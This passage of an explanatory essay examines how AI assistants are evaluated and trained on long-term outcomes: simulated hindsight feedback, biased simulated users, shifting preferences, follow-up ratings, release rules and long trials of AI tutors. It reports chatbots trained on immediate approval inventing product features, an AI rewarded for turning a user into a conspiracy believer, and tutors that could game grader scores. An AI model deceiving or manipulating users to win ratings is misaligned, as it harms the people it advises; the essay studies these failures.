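Training on immediate feedback leaves out step 2. The chatbots were small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the simulator. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

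They scored true utility as −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
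|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost completely satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, since only unsuitable purchases score below zero. They would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to invent features. In one example, it told a customer who wanted to watch 3D films that the cheapest television could play them, although the table didn't include this information. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the information was missing and recommended a more expensive model that could play them.

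A second training method gave similar results, and so did tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The improvement in honesty also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its tendency to adjust answers to suit the user's stated preferences hardly changed.

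### Two hundred shoppers learn what they bought

Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with simulated hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and then the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

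| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically equal, but the second ratings made the difference obvious.

The typical participant finished in under five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or lived with a disappointing television. The experiment shows that people judge advice better once they know a clear fact about its result, but not how they would judge advice whose results emerge over months, or whether a simulator could predict those results. Prediction was also easy for the simulator in the training experiment, because the product table contained the answer.

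### Consequences the simulator doesn't know

To train Tutor A, which gives full answers on request, with simulated hindsight, a company would need a simulator that predicts next year's exam marks. A simulator built with the Turkish trial's results might predict lower marks. One built before anyone had run such trials would probably have predicted high marks, based on pupils' excellent practice scores. Similarly, a simulator built from 1988 cardiology would probably have forecast that encainide saves lives. If nobody has observed a slow harm, the simulated future will probably omit it, and the rater will approve with more confidence than they would have without the simulation.

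Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do little damage, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says and so give it no incentive to mislead. That holds for the facts of a given product, but the chatbot still influences which action the user takes, and the simulator may overrate some actions. If it wrongly predicts that people are glad to have bought extended warranties, training will teach the chatbot to recommend them.

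Some consequences stay hidden even when the simulator is accurate. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, found that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain, because nothing about the purchase revealed that a cheaper model would have worked. Raters who saw all the facts about every option would have caught the omission, but real users seldom have that information.

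The simulator's training method also matters, because the pairwise comparisons that work for assistants can make its forecasts less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested this on a model that predicted what would happen when a robot pushed an object. The model's hazard forecasts began close to the truth. After training on comparisons from a truthful judge, it gave 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occur in the situation.

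### Simulated people are too agreeable

The method also needs a believable simulation of the user. Liang and colleagues checked theirs against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer took the same action as people 95% of the time and matched the majority's choice of the better store in all ten scenarios. Ten is a small sample, though, and a simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

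Larger comparisons are less favourable to simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration and gave more positive ratings, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Uniformly generous ratings would do little harm in a comparison of two chatbots, because they would favour both equally, but simulation errors can vary with task difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated an AI agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones.

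The most relevant evidence comes from Chen (2026). *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. A model read part of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. The simulation was accurate for people who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the model that the customer could lose interest mostly made it wrong about the buyers instead. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so an assistant trained on simulated customers could learn that pressure works better than it does.

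Simulated pupils have a different weakness. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving? (2026)* asked models to play students with a particular misconception, then gave them feedback that addressed that misconception or a different one. The choice of feedback made almost no difference, and the models dropped the misconception and solved the problem again either way. A company that tested Tutors A and B on such pupils might wrongly conclude that the two teach equally well.

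### When the rater has changed

Waiting for real people to give the rating avoids these errors, but by then their preferences may have changed. The formula for U assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that they don't. For example, after making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they were unsure at first. Someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice may therefore approve of the advice later partly because they followed it. Former clients can also praise a programme that harmed them, as many of the Cambridge-Somerville men did.

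The system itself can cause the change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result of the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Among people assigned to personal conversations with ChatGPT, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Participants could choose both. Neither share changed much among people assigned to non-personal topics. Some participants may have found the AI better than they expected, which would be a good reason to change their minds, but a rating at the end of the month can't distinguish this from a growing habit.

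Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why this matters for training. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now gives this a value of −100 each time, but the first exposure turns him into a believer, and believers give it +100. Suppose the AI shows him three:

- Bob as he was at the start would score the result −300.
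- Ratings at each moment would add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- Bob as he is at the end would score the result +300.

The latest rating gives the AI the strongest reward for changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count. Each rule either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran treat later approval as one requirement among several. A system would have to keep users' later regret below a set limit and respect limits on manipulation. This seems more sensible than maximising later approval, but so far it's only a mathematical outline. An evaluator would still have to decide how to measure manipulation.

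### Asking real users again

BITE, the system that Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose, is a Chrome extension. It looks for conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel, shopping and job applications. The user rates the answer straight away. If a related email, such as a hotel booking, later appears in Gmail, BITE shows the original question and answer again and asks whether the user would now change the rating. Seeing the old conversation means that users don't have to rely on memory alone.

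BITE also records which websites the user visited in between, since these can help explain a change of mind. The record includes page titles and times and stays on the user's computer. At each follow-up, BITE asks permission to share only the relevant entries from between the conversation and the email. Users can refuse, pause the collection or exclude websites. Three of the eight people who tested it wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

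The two-week test collected 182 conversations but only 71 pairs of ratings. Average trust fell by 0.38 points out of five. This was the only statistically significant change among five measures (p = 0.045), so it could well be due to chance. Repeated questions may also have changed the answers, since one participant said the surveys made her more critical of the AI's flattery. Researchers could separate the effect of consequences from the effect of being asked twice by choosing at random when to ask again.

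The email trigger is also a weak point. BITE requests a new rating only if the email and the conversation share more than half of the distinct words that appear in either. If a conversation has 300 distinct words and a confirmation email has 60, the overlap is at most 60/300, or 20%. BITE also misses outcomes that produce no email, such as a user's decision not to take a trip.

### Simulated or real consequences

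The two methods fail in different ways, as the table shows. The cost of real follow-ups is a rough estimate based on the $40 to $100 that each of BITE's testers earned.

| | Simulated hindsight | Real follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | More than two days to generate a full set of comparisons | As long as the consequences take |
| Cost | A few graphics processors | About $4.50 to $11 for each pair of ratings |
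| Consequences included | Those the simulator can predict | Those the user has noticed |
| Main sources of bias | Agreeable simulated users, wrong forecasts | Missing answers, changed tastes, repeated questions |

At those rates, 11,000 real follow-ups would cost roughly $50,000 to $124,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. The delay is a bigger obstacle, since the model may be out of use by the time the ratings arrive.

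A company could use a small number of real follow-ups to check a simulator. It would randomly select some conversations, have the simulator predict what each user would do and how they would rate the advice a month later, and then ask the users once the month has passed. If simulated users followed career advice twice as often as real ones, the company would know not to train on the simulator's career conversations. Neither group has tried this, and accurate predictions over a month would still be weak evidence that the simulator's forecasts for next year are accurate.

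## Deciding on a release before the outcome is known, 2026

A company with a new version of an AI tutor can release it to everyone, try it on some pupils first, or drop it. It can't wait for next year's exam results for every version, so it needs a way to tell when early evidence is strong enough to act on. In October 2026, Schultzberg of Spotify proposed a rule for companies that change an AI product often and know how their earlier changes turned out.

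### Ship, test or kill

Developers usually evaluate a change *offline* first, by running the new version on a fixed set of tasks and scoring its answers without involving users. Under Schultzberg's rule, a company releases the change immediately if the score rises enough, drops it if the score falls enough, and otherwise runs an A/B test on real users. The company sets these two cut-offs according to how much risk it will accept. If it accepts 5%, a change scoring exactly at the upper cut-off has a 5% chance of having no benefit or doing harm, and one at the lower cut-off has a 5% chance of being beneficial.

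The cut-offs depend on trial-level surrogacy, here meaning how well effects on the offline score have predicted effects on users across past changes. Schultzberg's illustration is an AI assistant for customer support. The offline score is the percentage of test replies that resolve the problem correctly. The outcome is the percentage of real customers who need neither a human agent nor a second contact within seven days. His invented figures, in percentage points, are:

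| | Offline score | Customers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of past changes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Spread (SD) of the true effects | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard error of each measured effect | 1 | 0.3 |

The true R-squared between the two effects is 0.6, but the company would observe a much lower figure. The variance of the measured offline effects is 2² + 1² = 5, of which four fifths is real and the rest is noise. For the outcome, 0.3² of the variance is real and another 0.3² is noise, so only half is real. The company would therefore see

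observed R-squared = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might conclude that its offline score is almost useless unless it subtracts the known noise.

The new change's offline score is noisy too, and the company has to allow for that when it makes a forecast. The covariance of the true effects is √0.6 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.465. Dividing by the measured variance of 5 gives 0.093, so each extra point on the offline score raises the expected benefit by 0.093 points:

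expected benefit = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

True effects scatter around this line with an SD of √(0.09 − 0.465² / 5) = 0.216. To keep the risk at 5%, the expected benefit must be 1.645 × 0.216 = 0.356 points. Solving for the offline gain gives

0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 3.8 points

The company can release a change without a live test if it gains at least that much, and should reject one that loses more than about 3.9 points. Even with a fairly good offline score, only about 7% of changes would qualify for release and 2.5% for rejection. The other 90% would still need a live test. If the company accepts a 10% risk, the threshold for release falls to 2.9 points and 14% of changes qualify.

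The rule limits how often a shipped change fails to help, but not how much damage a failed change does. A company might accept a 5% chance that a few more customers have to call back. It should be more careful with a change that could set back a pupil's education, even if the probability is the same.

### Errors in the forecast

A real company has to estimate all these figures from its own records. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit, a company with 100 past changes had a one in five chance of setting a cut-off that let through more failures than it intended. With 400 past changes, the chance was 6%. Hidden differences between changes were a bigger problem. When one change in five followed a different pattern from the rest, 26% of shipped changes failed to help users, although the company had set a 10% limit.

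Many companies use an AI model to score the answers, and it may judge the old and new versions differently. Suppose a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the AI grader correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, it should report a gain of 1.7 points (0.85 × 2). But if the new version has an unfamiliar style and the grader correctly labels only 87% of its good answers, the new version's score drops by 1.95 points (3% of 65). The company then sees a fall of 0.25 points even though the new version is better. Adding test questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct this error. To detect it, people would have to mark a sample of answers from both versions.

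Schultzberg also tried the rule on the 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. Noise would have reduced R-squared by only about a third, so it can't explain why the AI's ratings of clarity hardly predicted clicks. More likely, being informative isn't what makes people click on a headline. Under the rule, all 183 would have gone to a live test. This was the right decision for such a poor surrogate, but it doesn't show how well the rule works when the offline score is good enough to use.

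### Why a company has to keep checking

Once a company starts using the rule, it runs live tests only on changes with middling offline scores. It releases changes with large offline gains untested, so if those changes stop helping users, the company has no data that would show it.

This could easily happen if developers work to raise the offline score. In one simulation, the company considered 150 changes per round and accepted a 10% risk. From the seventh round, offline gains above two points brought users no further benefit. The company kept shipping about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them did no good or did harm. Watching the remaining live tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

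Schultzberg's remedy is a random audit. The company still ships changes that pass the cut-off, but for some of them it keeps a small group of users on the old version and compares the two. It has to pick the audited changes at random, since staff might otherwise choose the ones they already doubt. With audits of 40% of the shipped changes, the company noticed the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds. The number of failed changes it shipped after the problem began fell from 59 to 23. Auditing fewer changes would cost less, but the company would take longer to notice the problem.

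### When the outcome takes years

Customer support is a convenient example because the outcome is known after seven days. When the outcome is an exam a year away, no company has a set of past changes with known results. Schultzberg assumes at least 100 such changes in the simulations. A company that could run ten trials at a time, each lasting a year, would need ten years to collect that many, and the oldest trials would be of tutors very different from the one it wanted to release.

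Audits would also come too late to prevent much harm. In the simulation, about six of the changes shipped in each round failed to help. If a round were a month and the outcome took a year, the company would ship about 70 more such changes before the first audited results arrived.

The rule is more practical with an outcome that takes weeks, such as an unaided test a week after the lesson. A company could build up a useful record of those results fairly quickly, then use a few year-long trials to check whether the test predicts exam results. But two good links don't guarantee a good chain. Suppose that across many changes, effects on the offline score have a correlation of 0.8 with effects on the one-week test, and those have a correlation of 0.8 with effects on the exam. The correlation between the offline score and the exam could then be anywhere from

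0.8 × 0.8 − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28

to 1. The company therefore needs some direct evidence on exams, however good its earlier measures look.

### Following users after the release

A company can release a new version of a tutor to most pupils and still study it by keeping a random group on the old version as a holdout, as online platforms do. It should set up the holdout before the release because, as with accelerated approval for drugs, a company whose product is already selling well has little reason to spend money on finding out whether it does harm.

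Another option is to give access in stages. If chance decides which schools get the tutor this year and which get it next year, the later schools serve as a comparison group and every school eventually gets it. Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, missed this opportunity. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* described a plan to start with 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 in September 2025 and add 38,000 a year later, in vocational schools and the new tenth grade. In November 2026 Eurydice, a European education information network, reported that the programme had expanded across general and vocational education. The pupils who start first in a rollout like this differ from the later ones in age or type of school, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the AI from those differences. Even with a random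 order, the clean comparison lasts only a year. After that, researchers can measure the effect of starting a year earlier, but not the effect of having the tutor at all.

For outcomes further away, a company could recruit a panel of users whom researchers contact repeatedly, and ask them at sign-up for permission to look up their exam results or later course choices. Those records would also cover pupils who stop using the tutor or ignore the surveys. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose large panels shared by several organisations. Participants would try commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe how they used them, adapted them or gave up on them. Schwartz and Waters compare this with monitoring a drug after its approval. Such monitoring is good at finding unexpected problems, but a panel would also need randomly assigned groups to detect a harm that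 is slow and common.

Researchers can also test pupils, without AI help, several times, for example after a week, three months and a year. But an early test also gives pupils practice, so it could change the result of a later one. The safest solution is to divide each tutor's pupils into random groups and test each group on a different date. This requires more pupils, because each result comes from only one group.

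In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 280 people to exercise alone, with another person, or with one of two AI partners that differed in appearance. The six-month trial was designed to compare participants' monthly steps before, during and after their time with a partner. People felt a stronger social presence from human partners, while AI partners gave steadier encouragement. With an average of 70 people per group, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.47 standard deviations or larger. Most long-term effects in education research are far smaller.

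### How many people a long trial needs

Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD in exam scores between two tutors. The formula used earlier for comparing tutors gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 pupils per tutor

If 30% of pupils will be missing from the exam results, the company has to start with 1,570 / 0.7, or about 2,240 pupils per tutor. The larger sample restores the lost precision but does not remove bias from unequal attrition. Even if each group loses 30%, a true gap of 0.1 SD disappears from the results if the pupils missing from the worse tutor's group would have scored a third of an SD lower than those missing from the better tutor's group (0.3 × 0.33 = 0.1).

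Schools often prefer to give a whole class the same tutor. This also increases the number of pupils needed, because anything else the class shares affects all its results. Among calculus classes at the US Air Force Academy, these shared effects had an SD of 0.16, or about 2.6% of the variance in scores. With 20 pupils per class, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.026 ≈ 1.5, to roughly 2,300 per tutor before any losses.

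A holdout can be smaller if the company has results for many other users. With exam scores for 20,000 pupils on the new tutor, about 820 pupils on the old one would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD. A smaller holdout is easier to justify when the company expects the new tutor to be better, because fewer pupils go without it.

### Comparison groups that find their own AI

These figures rest on the assumption that pupils use only the tutor they were given. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, 79% had used AI for schoolwork at home, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education.

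Suppose 95% of pupils who are offered a tutor use it, and 79% of the comparison group regularly use something equivalent. The trial then measures only 95 − 79 = 16% of the tutor's effect. An effect of 0.1 SD shrinks to 0.016 SD, and the trial needs about 61,000 pupils per group to detect it. (This is a pessimistic example, because having used AI for homework is not the same as using it regularly.)

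A trial of AI against no AI may be impossible in many schools. Researchers could more practically assign every pupil an AI tutor and vary how it behaves. The question is then narrower, but it is usually the one a company faces when it chooses between two versions. Pupils whose tutor only gives hints can still ask ChatGPT for the answer, so researchers would have to ask both groups regularly which other tools they use. They would still have to compare all the pupils assigned to each version, including those who used other tools.

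### Consent, privacy and harm

A long trial gives some people what may turn out to be the worse product. This is easiest to defend when experts disagree about which version is better, as they might about Tutors A and B, and when the company would otherwise have guessed. An independent board could check the results at fixed dates and stop the trial, as the board did in CAST. But until the exam, the board would have only the early measures, and the trial is needed because nobody knows whether those can be trusted.

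People also have to agree to take part. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that participants who know they are being recorded may talk to a chatbot differently, and that people willing to join such a study may not be typical. Assigning versions at random helps with the first problem, because both groups know they are being recorded. It doesn't help if the people who refuse are those who would have been most affected.

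Conversations with a tutor or adviser can reveal a lot about a person, and linking them to school or health records makes a leak more damaging. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics listed 12 risks in Estonia's programme. According to AI Leap, which commissioned the analysis, one is that pupils' data could reach unauthorised people or be used against pupils' interests. Companies can reduce this risk by separating the data. A school authority could replace names with codes and send exam scores to independent researchers, who would know which tutor each pupil used but never see the conversations. The company would receive only the average difference in scores. For studies that do need the conversations, Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques such as adding random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise hides what any one person said but mostly cancels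 out across thousands of people.

### Will the model still exist?

An obvious objection to a year-long trial is that the company will have replaced the model before the results arrive, so they seem of little use to someone deciding whether to release the next version.

But a company can compare behaviours that outlast any single version, such as a tutor giving answers on request or prompting pupils to find them, or an adviser tending to agree with users or to challenge them. The Turkish school trial and the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues already made such comparisons.

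A longer trial could continue through several updates. The company would first define the behaviour precisely, for example by requiring that fewer than 5% of Tutor B's exchanges give a full solution before the pupil has made an attempt. Each pupil's tutor would keep the same behaviour all year. When a new model came out, both groups would switch to it on the same day, and researchers would check a sample of conversations to confirm that the two tutors still differed as intended. The exam would then measure the behaviour's average effect across the year's models.

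The result might still not apply to the next model. Hints did better than plain answers when teachers wrote them but worse when GPT-5 wrote them, so their quality may matter as much as the decision to give them, and quality changes with each model. Researchers could check whether a behaviour has the same effect in two models, but this is expensive. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two effects takes about 12,500 people in total, four times as many as detecting a single effect of 0.1 SD. A new kind of product, such as an agent that completes the homework by itself, would need new trials anyway.

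OpenAI seems to accept that research has to outlast its models. The SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes a network of researchers meant to continue through future releases. OpenAI says some of the network's questions may take years to answer, and it plans to combine long trials with shorter studies that give earlier signals.

### OpenAI's study in Estonia

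In March 2026 OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it created with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to track how pupils' learning changes as they use ChatGPT. Classifiers search conversations stripped of personal details for moments when a pupil is learning something. AI graders then score whether the pupil achieved the goal and whether ChatGPT taught well. Other graders look for changes in the same pupil's persistence or planning over time. Pupils also take established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking before, during and after using ChatGPT. Schools can add exam scores and attendance.

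OpenAI and its partners are testing the suite over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian pupils aged 16 to 18, and OpenAI says a randomised trial is under way to validate it. If the study randomly assigned these pupils individually, half to each of two tutors, it could detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how the trial assigns pupils, and assigning whole schools would make it less sensitive.

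Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted in March that nobody had published long-term results. OpenAI returned to the subject in November with *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* and the longer report that Park summarises. According to Park, the report still contains no measurements of learning.

The Estonian programme gives an early sign of how pupils' progress might be judged if ratings were the only evidence. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes the programme's main tool as an app built in collaboration with OpenAI and Tartu researchers. They adapted it to prompt pupils with questions instead of simply giving answers, according to a New York Times report cited in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. In the first year, 182 people gave the app an average rating of only 3.07 out of 5. Technical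 faults or bad questions may explain the low score. But Tutor B would also get worse ratings than Tutor A, so the score gives Estonia no reason to switch to an app that hands out answers. Estonia needs the pupils' later results to decide.

Unlike exam scores, the automatic graders may misread a pupil's state of mind. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to estimate changes in users from their conversations, but they warn that models that infer someone's psychological state from text can be unreliable unless researchers have validated them for that purpose. A pupil who stops asking for help may have become more independent or may have lost interest. OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models. If it trains a tutor on the graders' scores, the tutor could learn to produce conversations that score well without helping pupils learn, much as Schultzberg's simulated company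 raised its offline score without helping customers. Exam results that OpenAI never uses for training would be a good way to detect this.

There is also a conflict of interest. OpenAI sells the product, helped to build the app and the measuring tools, and would benefit from a good result. Tartu researchers worked on the app and are now helping to evaluate it. The involvement of two universities is some protection, but a study this large involves many choices about which outcomes to report and which pupils to leave out, and people who hope for a particular answer can make those choices badly without noticing. In its November report, OpenAI recommends that governments insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. In Estonia, that could mean registering the main outcomes before anyone sees the data, having researchers with no part in the app analyse the exam scores, and publishing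 the results whatever they show.
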